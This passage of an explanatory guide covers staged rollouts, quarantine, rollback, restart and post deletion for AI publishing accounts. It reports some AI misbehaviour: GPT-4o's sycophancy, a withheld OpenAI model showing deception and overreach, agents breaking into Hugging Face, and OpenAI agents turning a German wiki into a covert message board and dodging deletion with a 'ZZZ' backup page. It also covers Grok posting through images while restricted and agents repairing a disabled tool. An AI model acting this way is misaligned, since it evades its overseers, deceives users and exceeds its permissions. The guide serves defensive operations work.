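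Google reports that new software and configuration changes trigger most of its incidents, so it makes sense to concentrate on them. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports the navigation app Waze's estimate that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, including most of those that affect users. The share is probably lower for a publishing account, because a harmful post is harder to detect than a crash.

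### How many replies a stage needs

Suppose the new model has a fault that makes one reply in 1,000 harmful. If replies are independent, the chance that n of them are all harmless is 0.999^n. For a 95% chance of at least one harmful reply, this has to fall to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

Dividing three by the fault's rate gives roughly the number of replies needed to detect it. If one reply in 1,000 is harmful, that number is 3,000. A canary group that writes 1% of 100,000 daily replies would reach it in three days, with about three harmful replies. A full release would produce about 100 harmful replies a day.

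Many canary stages are shorter than this. According to Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?*, they usually last between a few hours and a day, because they are meant to catch obvious failures such as a jump in crashes. After one day, the fault in this example would have had only a 63% chance of appearing.

Later stages can reveal rarer faults. The table assumes that each stage lasts three days.

| Canary share | Replies written | Rarest fault with a 95% chance of appearing | Harmful replies a day if released to everyone |
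|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| 10% | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| 50% | 150,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 2 |

Smaller accounts can't collect enough replies this way. The example account publishes 1,440 posts a day, so a 1% stage would need about seven months to reach 3,000. The restaurant agent, which posts once a day, would need more than eight years even if it used the new model for every post.

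### When the checks miss some faults

These figures give the chance that a harmful reply appears, but somebody still has to recognise it. If the checks catch 80% of harmful replies, the three-day stage has a 91% chance of catching at least one, and it takes about 3,750 replies to bring that chance back to 95%. If the checks detect four kinds of fault out of five and always miss the fifth, a longer wait won't raise the chance above 80%.

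False flags make the comparison harder. The classifier described earlier flags 1% of good posts, so it would flag about 30 of 3,000 replies from a healthy model and 32 from the faulty one. Chance alone often produces a bigger difference. To have an 80% chance of noticing the rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the operator would need about 100,000 canary replies, which would take 100 days at a 1% rollout. A person could find the problem much sooner by reading the 32 flagged replies, since two or three of them should be harmful.

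A smaller canary group reduces the number of harmful replies published between finding a fault and stopping the release. If the operator takes eight hours to act, a full release publishes about 33 more harmful replies, while a 1% stage has a 28% chance of publishing any more. The size of the group doesn't change the number of harmful replies needed to find the fault. With every reply checked, an average of 1.25 go out by the time one is caught, whether the release covers 1% of replies or all of them.

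### Public posts have no small audience

A company that runs a private chatbot can show a new version to 1% of its users, and nobody else sees the answers. A publishing account can have the new model write only 1% of its public replies, but it can't limit who reads, copies or screenshots them.

Staging therefore limits the number of harmful posts but not the audience for each. If one reply in 100 goes viral, the chance that at least one harmful reply does is about 3% with three harmful replies and 63% with the 100 from a day of full release.

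The two groups can also affect each other. Google describes a user whose first request goes to the canary version. The answer changes what the user asks next, and that request goes to the control version. On a social network, the old model could read a false claim in the new model's public reply and repeat it. The comparison would then show no problem, because both groups would look equally bad. To reduce this risk, the operator can assign whole conversations to one model and give the canary version its own copy of the memory. A fixed limit on harmful posts also helps, because it still works when both groups get worse.

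Operators have several substitutes for a small audience.

| Substitute | What the public sees | Faults it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A share of replies | Every reply from the new version | Faults in the account's own posts, rare faults |
| A minor account | Posts that few people follow | Attacks that only a well-known account attracts, errors on topics it doesn't cover |
| One language | Every post in that language | Mistranslations and local errors in other languages |
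| Unpublished drafts | Nothing | Readers' reactions, attacks that build over several messages, loops with other accounts |

The safest way to start a rollout is with private drafts. The old model answers in public while the new one drafts a private answer to the same request. Google calls this copying of live traffic "teeing". The operator has to pay for two models, but if the new one drafts an answer to every request, it produces 3,000 drafts in 43 minutes. A full day of drafts would have a 95% chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects one reply in 33,000.

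Google warns that copied traffic is a weaker test for systems that remember earlier events. This applies to conversations, because users respond to the old model's public answers, so the test never shows what would follow from the new model's answers. A draft version of Tay could not have got into a loop, because no other account would have seen its posts and replied.

The drafting program must also be unable to act. Google gives the example of test traffic that causes a billing system to charge real customers. An agent meant only to write drafts could similarly send real emails if its tools still work, so the operator should remove its credentials or connect it to dummy services.

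A minor account exposes the new version to real readers, but slowly. At 100 posts a day, it takes a month to publish 3,000. Releasing the new version in only one language, with few speakers, keeps the audience small, but it is a poor choice if nobody on the staff can read that language.

### CrowdStrike's unstaged updates

The security company CrowdStrike released its software in stages, but not the data files describing the suspicious behaviour that the software looked for. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company tried new software on its own computers, then released it to early adopters and finally to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. The data files went straight to customers so that the company could respond quickly to new attacks.

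On 19 July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike file crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had affected about 8.5 million devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. The crashes disrupted hospitals, airlines and other organisations. Ten days later, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of the usual number of Windows computers were connected again.

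CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch that had been in the software since February. The new file required the software to check 21 pieces of information, but the software had only 20 and crashed when it tried to read the missing one. Four earlier files of the same type had worked because they accepted any value for the 21st item, so the software never had to look it up. Their success was one of CrowdStrike's reasons for trusting the new file. Google Cloud's staged release in 2025 also gave unwarranted confidence, because it never ran the faulty check.

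A canary group would very probably have caught this fault. Computers crashed soon after loading the file, so a trial on a few hundred should have revealed it within minutes. CrowdStrike now releases these files to larger and larger groups, waits after each step and rolls the release back if it finds a problem.

An operator who stages every new model could still make the mistake of editing the instructions for the whole account at once. An instruction change led to Grok's antisemitic posts, so instruction changes also need to be staged, except for emergency edits that can only reduce what the account publishes.

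### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI tested its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on a small group of users, but the results misleadingly favored the update. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. ChatGPT answers users privately rather than publishing posts, but an operator could misread a canary test of public posts in the same way.

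According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The new model generally looked good in OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead.

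Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's behaviour found this version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. Managers approved it anyway because users in the test had come back more often.

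The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI then monitored it for two days, so the waiting period came after the full release instead of before it. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday, three days after the release was complete, it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Fortune reports that free users got the old version back before paying users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

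Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to overrule its expert testers on the basis of automated tests and A/B results. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, instead emphasises that OpenAI had no measurement that could show the model was odd. Both explanations are plausible, and neither suggests a larger test group would have helped. If users liked the flattery, testing with more of them would only have made the wrong answer look more certain.

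A publishing account has the same problem if its operator judges a new version by likes and reposts. Vosoughi and colleagues found that people retweet false claims more than true ones, so a model that invents exciting stories could easily outscore an accurate one. The operator needs people to fact-check a sample of the canary posts.

The Decoder also reports that the version OpenAI restored had sycophancy problems of its own. Comparing a canary group with a control group can't reveal a fault that both versions share.

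### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if they were hard to measure and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before release.

OpenAI's record since then is mostly consistent with these promises. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* notes that OpenAI described GPT-5, released in August 2025, as less sycophantic. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October update reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65–80%. Both are the company's own assessments. The Decoder reports that OpenAI brought back a warmer tone that same month because users missed GPT-4o's friendliness, so the commercial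 pressure to please users remained.

The strongest evidence that OpenAI now blocks launches over behaviour came in September 2026, when it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned release. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its assigned task without checking back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) adds that it had become more persistent in completing tasks. It is less clear that OpenAI would hold back a model that users liked and only a few testers distrusted, as happened in 2025.

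OpenAI has also added an earlier stage. GPT-6 Astra and similar models must pass an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended, before the company's staff can use them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Staff who use a model before its public release can act as a canary group, but a model at this stage can still do harm if it can reach the internet. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were still in testing.

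### Faults that a stage may never trigger

The calculation of 3,000 replies assumes that the fault is equally likely to appear in any of them. Some faults appear only after a particular trigger, and extra replies won't reveal them if that trigger never occurs.

Suppose a model invents casualty figures whenever a major disaster is in the news, and such disasters happen about once a month. A three-day stage has only about a 10% chance of including one, however many replies the account writes. The operator can improve the odds of catching the fault by having the new model draft answers to saved requests from past disasters. Leaving a small control group on the old model for a few months after the release may also help, because the operator can see whether the new model handles the next disaster worse.

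Hostile users are difficult to sample because there may be few of them until somebody finds a weakness. If 50 people are trying to break the account and the software assigns users at random, there is a 60% chance that none of them is in a 1% canary group. After the full release, one person who finds a weakness can share it with thousands of others. Tay's attackers found one that Microsoft's own tests had missed. Paying skilled testers to attack the canary version is a better check than waiting for real attackers to land in the canary group.

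A staged rollout can also miss problems caused by memory, because memory keeps changing after the release. A version that behaves well for three days has only three days of new memories, and a false memory saved in the sixth week can still change what it posts. OpenAI found that users' stored memories made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse in some cases. Testing the new version with a copy of the account's existing memory shows how it handles old entries, but not what it will save later. The Blue Heron post didn't follow a release, so the agent's owner had no change to roll out in stages.

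## Isolating the account, restoring an earlier version and restarting

After a halt, the operator of a publishing account has to find the fault, undo it and decide when the account can post again. This is much easier if the evidence is intact and the system can run without posting publicly.

### Putting an account in quarantine

Quarantine keeps the restaurant agent running so that its owner can watch it make the mistake again, which isn't possible if the agent is switched off. Its posting tool saves each draft to a queue instead of sending it, and the agent's credential lets it read the platform but not post, like or send messages. The tool shouldn't just return errors, because the agent might try to repair it, as the Bau Lab agents repaired their mail connection.

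The owner should copy everything before changing anything, since an agent's ordinary work can destroy evidence. OpenClaw agents edit their own instructions and condense long conversations, so running one for even another hour may erase the text that led to a bad post. The copy should include the logs, memory, instructions, settings, schedule and unsent drafts, as well as the web pages the agent had read, because those pages may change. The owner should store this copy where the agent can't write to it, and use a second copy for experiments.

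Quarantine has to cover every kind of output. When xAI restricted Grok in July 2025, NPR reported that the account appeared to stop giving text answers but kept producing images before later stopping those too. thezvi's *No, Grok, No* quotes a user who noticed that Grok was trying to answer people through the images.

### Holding posts back for a few minutes

A publishing delay briefly quarantines every post. The software checks each post as soon as the agent writes it but waits, say, 15 minutes before publishing it. An operator who halts the account during that time can stop the post from appearing, as long as the halt also freezes the queue.

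Let L be the publishing delay. Harmful posts written after the first catch start to go out only once L has passed. If the response delay D is at least as long as L, the expected exposure becomes:

expected exposure = v × [1/(q·d) + r·p·(D − L)]

The operator therefore gains exactly L. With a 15-minute publishing delay, the example account's limit rises from 55 minutes to 70. At 600 posts an hour, the limit rises from 5.5 minutes to 20.5, a much larger proportional increase.

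If an operator halts the account before the 15 minutes are up, the post that set off the alarm never goes out. Readers then see only the harmful posts that the check missed earlier, so even the account with 50,000 views per post would stay within its budget on average.

All this depends on a check that works before publication. Readers can't complain about a post they can't see, so the Blue Heron post would still have gone out after a 15-minute wait. But delaying a daily restaurant note by several hours does little harm, and would give the owner time to glance at it and object.

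Other accounts are useful mainly because they publish quickly. People often ask Grok whether a new post on X is true. According to Pfeffer and colleagues, a typical tweet gets about a quarter of its first-day views within 20 minutes, so a later fact-check misses those readers. Delaying a flood warning could do much more harm.

To avoid slowing every post, an operator can delay only some, such as those that accuse a named person or business. It can also switch the delay on when the circuit breaker's running sum starts to rise. This slows the account only when something seems wrong, but it gives no protection against a fault that the classifier can't detect.

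### What a rollback has to restore

Restoring last week's instructions doesn't restore last week's account if anything else has changed. A saved version needs six parts.

| Part | What to save | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, or its files if they are public | The same instructions produce different posts |
| Instructions | Every file, with dates | Nobody can tell which wording was in use |
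| Code that assembles the prompt | The code and its flag settings | Old instructions return, or current ones drop out |
| Tools | The list of tools, their settings and permissions | The agent can still do things the old version couldn't |
| Memory | Dated copies, with the source of each entry | False claims come back |
| Retrieved sources | Copies of the pages and posts the agent read | The owner can't reproduce the mistake |

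It also helps to log the full text the model receives each time, after the code assembles it. Otherwise an operator may study a clean instruction file while the model receives something different.

The model may be the hardest part to keep, because most operators rent it. xAI stopped serving several models, including Grok 3, after 15 May 2026. Willison quotes an angry customer who had just spent time and money moving to Grok 4.1 Fast, then got less than two weeks' notice that it would be withdrawn too. An operator who relies on a hosted model should have a second model tested and ready, or keep the files of a model with public weights.

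Instructions are easier to restore because they are only text. Willison turned Anthropic's public archive of its chat instructions, which goes back to July 2024, into separate files that show what changed between versions. Outside sources are harder to restore because they belong to someone else. Lawfare found signs of a mass rewrite of Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, on 14 March 2026. Many suggested edits once listed as "accepted" now appear as "rejected", so an agent's owner couldn't rely on the site's records to learn what a page used to contain.

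### Finding the last good version

Software companies number and date their releases, so they can usually identify the last good one. An agent that edits its own instructions may produce a new, untested version every day, and its owner may not know what the current one contains. The MJ Rathbun agent's instructions, for example, had changed since its owner first wrote them. The version from just before the first harmful post isn't necessarily good, because a false claim can stay in the agent's memory for weeks before a question brings it up.

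If the owner has daily copies, they can find the change that caused the fault by repeatedly halving the range of copies to search. The owner tests the middle copy, then searches the earlier copies if the fault appears and the later ones if it doesn't. Six tests are enough to pick out one day in 64. But if the fault spoils only one draft in 20, the owner needs 59 drafts per test for a 95% chance of seeing it. If a faulty copy passes by chance, the owner moves on to the later copies and misses the change. Keeping the risk of this error to about 5% across all six tests takes about 93 drafts per test. The method assumes that the owner recognises every bad draft and that the fault, once it arrived, stayed.

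If the search leads to a copy from two weeks ago, restoring it would also remove two weeks of true notes, possibly including a correction. The alternative is to delete only the false entry and anything the agent derived from it, such as a list of restaurants to avoid. That works for one identifiable claim, like the Blue Heron closure, if each entry records its source. If a stranger may have planted instructions in the agent's memory, it is safer to restore the whole old copy and add the true notes back after reading them.

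Owners can avoid much of this work by letting the agent propose changes to its instructions but not apply them. The last version the owner approved is then a reasonable one to restore, though the agent's memory will still change every day.

### Grok's failure in July 2025

The repair of Grok after its antisemitic posts is unusually well documented. xAI published its explanation late on 11 July 2025. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) summarises it, and the web page *groks instructies* reproduces it in full.

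According to xAI, the problem began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, when an update to code that runs before the model unexpectedly attached old instructions that xAI had retired. Staff noticed bad replies on the morning of 8 July. They ran ablations, tests that remove one part of a system at a time to see whether the fault goes away, and traced the problem to three lines. These instructed Grok to be blunt and not worry about offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Together they made Grok echo whatever views were already in a conversation, including hate speech.

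xAI disabled the account's replies at about 3:13 p.m., some 16 hours after the update and at least three hours after staff had noticed the problem. It gives "increased abusive usage" as the reason for the halt. Ablations need a copy of the system but not a live account, so xAI could have halted Grok first and run them in quarantine.

xAI then deleted the old instructions and restructured the surrounding code. It replayed the posts and threads that had set Grok off, added monitoring and pre-release checks, and promised to publish the new instructions. By the time Engadget reported the apology, the account was answering people again.

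Two months earlier, Grok had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI had blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that the company promised to stop employees from changing the instructions without review. It also planned to monitor Grok constantly, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. Reviewing the instruction file wouldn't necessarily catch lines that other code adds to it. Grok still posted for 16 hours, although constant monitoring should have helped.

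### What outsiders could check

xAI's explanation can't account for the whole failure, because some of the antisemitic replies came before the update. TechCrunch covered them on 6 July in *'Improved' Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood's 'Jewish executives'* (Ha, 2025). The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade* describes the same exchange, in which Grok agreed that a particular group used Hollywood to spread subversive themes and named Jewish executives.

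Grok's public instructions had also changed. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports new lines telling Grok to assume that the media's subjective viewpoints were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. NPR dates the change to the weekend before the failure and reports that xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line on 8 July. xAI's statement attributes the failure only to the attached instructions. A user quoted by thezvi pointed to another edit, two days earlier, that had removed cautions about posts on X and search results.

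Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that the line about not being afraid to offend people appears nowhere in xAI's published history of Grok's instructions. This is consistent with xAI's explanation that code attached the line, but anyone checking the published history would have missed it. xAI was updating that history by hand, and Willison recommended automating the updates. Gruber (2025) points out that publishing the instructions had been xAI's main argument for trusting it after the failure in May.

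xAI also says that the fault had nothing to do with the underlying model. Early reports that the private version of Grok behaved normally seem to support this. But Read, in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, passes on a suspicion that the public account was already running Grok 4, before its official launch, because it had answered a question as if it were Musk. If the two versions ran different models, the private one's good behaviour would be weak evidence. Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, thought a change in training more likely than a faulty instruction, according to Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*. However, Messing was judging the public line, before xAI had described the other three.

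Musk's claim that users had manipulated an overly compliant bot is harder to believe. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts* reports that the historian Angus Johnston disputed it. Johnston said that in one widely shared thread, Grok introduced the antisemitism itself and kept going while several users objected.

Most likely, several changes contributed and the one on 7 July made things much worse. An outsider would need the exact model, code and threads to test this. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a partial test of this kind. Times reporters gave Grok the instructions xAI had used at different times and compared its answers to 41 political questions. This reproduced shifts in the political slant of Grok's answers, but the reporters could test only the instructions they could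 obtain.

The Times also found that on 15 July, a week after removing the "politically incorrect" line, xAI brought back earlier instructions that allowed such answers. This was safe if xAI's explanation is right, but if the line had contributed to the failure, xAI had restored part of the cause.

### When an account reads its own old posts

During the failure, Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game character. xAI launched a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July, and within days it was using the name too. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet and found the viral jokes about "MechaHitler".

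The model was new and xAI had deleted the old instructions, but the model used the old posts as a source when it searched the web. Restoring the version from 1 July wouldn't have prevented this if that version could also search the web. Opinions can return in the same way. According to *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk's views*, one user saw Grok 4 look up Grok's own reported positions before taking a side on Israel and Palestine.

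The restaurant agent could have the same problem. Suppose its owner deletes the false memory and restarts the agent. It searches for news about the Blue Heron and finds its own post, two reposts and a worried thread on a local forum. These look like four agreeing sources, but all of them stem from the agent's mistake.

xAI changed Grok's instructions on 15 July. Grok was no longer to trust outside sources about its own identity, behaviour or preferences, or to base its answers on what past versions of Grok had stated. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI was also working on a fix to the model itself for a related habit, looking up Musk's opinions.

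The new instructions address the surname problem, but they wouldn't help with a false claim about a café, and they depend on the model following them. A filter in the search tool is more reliable, because it can drop the account's own posts and anything that quotes or links to them. Screenshots and rewordings will still get through, so the owner should also save a correction to memory that says the Blue Heron is open and the notice concerned another café. For a while, the owner could also let the agent repeat claims about the subject only if it finds them in an original document, such as an inspection report.

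Old posts can also end up in a later model's training data. xAI has trained Grok on posts from X, so a future version could learn the "MechaHitler" story without searching for it. If it did, changing the search tool would not remove the story. Text written by other people can also steer an account. IBTimes UK (2026) reports that in August 2026 users got Grok to post offensive messages by exploiting the text in profile bios.

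### Deciding when to restart

Before restarting an account, the operator should know what caused the problem, without relying on the account's own explanation. CBS News reports that Grok acknowledged several times that it had misidentified a person, then repeated the claim, sometimes later in the same conversation. AFP's *Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025) reports that X briefly suspended Grok's account in August 2025 and restored it without an official explanation. Grok gave several explanations. NDTV quotes one that blamed antisemitic replies and another that blamed statements about genocide in Gaza.

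The operator should then reproduce the fault in quarantine by running the faulty version on the saved conversations. If the faulty version behaves well, the test is missing something, and a good result from the repaired version doesn't show that the repair worked. xAI ran the right kind of test when it replayed the threads that had triggered Grok, though it published no results. Replays need saved copies of the original posts and search results, because the live ones may have changed or disappeared.

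One harmless replay doesn't show that the repair worked, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. Suppose an operator replays 20 conversations that led to harmful replies, 15 times each. If all 300 new replies are harmless, the operator can be 95% confident that the repaired version fails in fewer than 1% of such replays, because 0.99^300 is about 5%. This result applies only to those 20 conversations, so the operator should add reworded versions and rerun the whole set on every later release.

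The account should return slowly, as in a circuit breaker's half-open state, but with a person reading the posts. Suppose the example account restarts at six posts an hour instead of 60 and the fault is still there. With a response delay of 55 minutes, the expected exposure is about 7,600 views instead of 20,000. Slow posting also delays detection. A reviewer would need to read 74 posts, which would take a little over 12 hours at this rate, to have a 95% chance of catching at least one harmful post, so an hour without one would be almost no evidence that the fault is gone.

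A restarted account's first readers may be unusually hostile. Engadget reports that when Grok returned, trolls called for "MechaHitler" to come back, and Grok used the name again in its replies to them. A restarted account could publish only its own posts for the first few days, with replies turned off.

Finally, one named person should decide on the restart and record the reasons. The credential that allows public posting should stay revoked until that person issues a new one. Microsoft put Tay back online by accident, apparently without anyone deciding to. Sometimes an outside body also has a say. Free Malaysia Today's *Access to Grok on X restored* (2026) reports that Malaysia's communications regulator lifted its block on Grok in January 2026 after X committed to further safety measures. Such a commitment is weaker evidence than a passed test.

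### Restarting early or staying off

Every extra day of testing means losing ordinary posts. Suppose the example account's operator thinks there is a 20% chance that the fault remains, and that another day of tests would cut this to 10%. If a full-speed restart with the fault still present leads to 20,000 harmful views, the extra day prevents 2,000 of them on average. It also prevents 1,440 posts that would have had 7.2 million views. Waiting is worthwhile only if preventing one harmful view is worth losing 3,600 ordinary ones.

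Losing those views does almost no harm if the account publishes football scores that readers can find elsewhere, so the operator can wait. The case for restarting early is much stronger for an account that publishes flood warnings, perhaps with a person approving each post until the tests are complete. Later days of testing also usually achieve less. If a second day cuts the chance only from 10% to 8%, it prevents 400 harmful views for the same loss of views.

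A slow restart is often better than either choice. If the operator restarts today at six posts an hour, the expected harm is 20% of about 7,600 views, or roughly 1,500. That is less than the 2,000 expected from waiting a day and then restarting at full speed. The account also publishes 144 posts in the meantime. If the fault is still there, the checks will almost certainly have caught it by the end of the day. The exception is a fault the checks always miss, but at six posts an hour a person has time to read every post.

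Operators may also restart early for commercial reasons. xAI had already planned to launch Grok 4 when the failure occurred, and it went ahead the day after halting the account. If xAI had asked the new model its name in private, with web search on, it would probably have found the surname problem before the launch.

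## Removing what has already been published

Repairing an account does not remove its old posts. The operator can usually delete the originals within minutes, but copies remain on other servers, in search results and on readers' phones. Deletion also does nothing for people who have already read the posts.

### Where copies remain

Suppose the restaurant agent published its false report about the Blue Heron on Bluesky and on Mastodon, a social network made up of independently run servers. By the time the owner deletes both posts, other people and programs have copied them.

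| Where a copy is | What deleting the original does | What the owner can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The platform's caches (temporary stored copies) | Text and images may stay available until the caches refresh | Check the post's and image's addresses while logged out |
| Search engines | Nothing until the search engine revisits the page | Report the result as outdated |
| Reposts made with the platform's own button | Usually removes them | Check a few |
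| Pasted copies and screenshots | Nothing | Ask each person who posted one |
| Web archives | Nothing | Ask the archive to hide its copy |
| Other servers in the network | Sends a request that they can miss or ignore | Write to the server's administrator |
| Datasets | Nothing to copies that people have downloaded | Ask the publisher to drop the post from the next version |

Mastodon's servers exchange posts through a standard called ActivityPub. When the agent posts, its server sends copies to its followers' servers, which store them. When the owner deletes the post, the agent's server sends a Delete message. According to W3C's *ActivityPub*, the official specification, a server that receives a Delete "SHOULD" remove its copy and may leave a marker called a Tombstone in its place. In web standards, "SHOULD" allows exceptions for good reasons, and W3C adds that the protocol cannot enforce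 deletion on another server. In *hubzilla won't delete-activity-inbox on server 2 server communication (activitypub w3c compliment)*, Jeremias describes a post that stayed online on a server running different software, Hubzilla, after its author deleted it on Mastodon.

*The Delete Activity And It's Misconceptions*, a guide for developers, argues that a server should treat its copies of other servers' posts as a cache, and a Delete as a notice that a copy may be out of date. The receiving server can check that the sender controls the post and then remove the copy at once, or it can hide the copy and ask the original server whether the post still exists. Some software keeps a Tombstone so that it won't download the deleted post again. An owner who runs the agent's Mastodon server should therefore keep it running until it has delivered the Deletes and answered any servers that ask about the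 posts.

Bluesky uses a different standard, the AT Protocol, which stores each account's posts on a home server. A request through Bluesky's *com.atproto.repo.deleteRecord* removes the post from that server. Relays, which AT Protocol describes as services that combine updates from many servers into one stream, then pass on a notice of the deletion. The notice leaves out the full post, so it doesn't spread the text again. AT Protocol's *Account lifecycles* warns that services further downstream can miss a deletion, and that the post may survive in an application that doesn't check with the home server. Even deleting the whole account may not remove every copy. In its terms, as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Bluesky Terms of Service*, Bluesky promises to notify other services but says it can't force them to act.

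### How many views deletion prevents

If a post's views halve at a steady rate, with a half-life of h, then by age a the share of its views that have already happened is:

share already seen = 1 − 2^(−a/h)

Deleting a post can prevent only the views it has not yet received. These are a fraction 2^(−a/h) of its total views, where a is the post's age at deletion and h is the half-life of its views. The tweets that Pfeffer and colleagues measured had a half-life of about 80 minutes. Deleting such a post after 30 minutes prevents 77% of its views, or about 3,900 of the 5,000 that the example account gets per post. After a day, the remaining views have halved 18 times, so deletion prevents almost none.

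The table applies the formula to other platforms, using Graffius's half-lives for engagement as a rough guide to views.

| Platform and half-life | Prevented after 30 minutes | After 4 hours | After a day | After a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, 80 minutes | 77% | 13% | Almost none | Almost none |
| Reddit, 2.5 hours | 87% | 33% | 0.1% | Almost none |
| LinkedIn, 23 hours | 99% | 89% | 49% | 0.6% |
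| YouTube, 10.6 days | Over 99% | 99% | 94% | 63% |
| Blogs, 2 years | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% | 99% |

The formula predicts that a tweet gets 16% of its views in the first 20 minutes, but the measured tweets got about 27% of their first-day views by then, so early deletion prevents somewhat fewer views than the table suggests. Late deletion may prevent more, because the 80-minute half-life is based only on first-day views and leaves out people who later find the post through a search. Posts worth deleting may also spread for longer. With the six-hour half-life that Chuai and colleagues found for reposts of flagged posts, deletion after a day would still prevent about 6% of views.

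Deleting harmful posts promptly can give an operator much more time to stop an account. In the earlier example, the account stopped after 55 minutes, having published four harmful posts that would eventually get 20,000 views. If the operator deletes all four when the account stops, they get only about 5,300 views. With the same prompt deletion, the operator could instead take about 2 hours 25 minutes to stop the account and still stay within the budget.

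Deleting the harmful posts works only if the operator can find all of them. The automatic check misses one in five, and deleting only the posts it flagged would leave the exposure at more than 8,000 views. The account published about 80 posts between the start of the fault and the halt, and a person reading 60 an hour would need 80 minutes to check them. Hiding all 80 at once and restoring the 76 harmless ones after reading them is safer. If the platform allows only one deletion at a time, the operator should start with the newest posts, which have the most views still to come.

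### The clean-up of DseWiki

Cleaning up can take much longer than posting, as a volunteer found in 2026 on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. Agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had filled it with messages to one another. Seetharaman and Satter's *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* reports more than 15,000 edits there. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published on collusion.wiki by the researchers who found the messages, counts about 18,000 posts across several sites. Their published dataset contains 14,666 edits, 13,403 of them on DseWiki, according to Cornelißen's *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen* (2026).

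The agents first edited DseWiki on 24 May. The volunteer noticed the unwanted pages on 2 June, according to Business Today. Activity jumped on 16 June, and TechSpot's *OpenAI agents turned an obscure German wiki into a message board* (2026) reports roughly 13,000 edits over the next seven days. The edits stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a few on 1 and 2 July.

At the busiest time, the volunteer deleted about 100 pages a day by hand while the agents created about 400. At those rates, the backlog grew each day by 300 pages, or three days of work. On 19 June an agent noticed that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order, and it created a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ". Agents also replaced the wiki's front page nine times with lists of links, and somebody had to restore it each time.

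The clean-up continued for about five weeks after 22 June and took tens of hours. At 100 pages a day, five weeks is enough to delete 3,500 pages, which fits reasonably well with the 4,584 pages in the dataset, since the volunteer had already deleted some and others were on different wikis.

Blocking new edits would have helped far more than deleting faster. Almost nine tenths of the edits in the dataset came in the week after 16 June, two weeks after the volunteer first noticed a problem. Locking the wiki during those two weeks would have prevented most of the work and inconvenienced hardly anyone, because collusion.wiki counts only 20 edits to the wiki in the previous decade. The volunteer could not have known that activity would jump. DseWiki began requiring a password for edits on 4 September, the day the story became public.

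The volunteer could also have locked the wiki and restored a backup from before 24 May, if one existed, since there were so few human edits to lose. On a busy wiki, restoring a backup would erase other people's work, so somebody would have to separate the agents' edits from theirs.

If the posting tool records the address of every post, the account's operator can use a program to hide them all in minutes, faster than a volunteer could. Without that record, even finding the posts is difficult. Satter and Seetharaman, in *Exclusive-OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, describe investigators who found similar messages on more than 10 other sites. They found many of these by searching for text or usernames that also appeared on DseWiki. The restaurant agent's owner could similarly search for distinctive phrases from the Blue Heron post, though this would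 miss most screenshots and rewordings.

### Making up for what deletion can't undo

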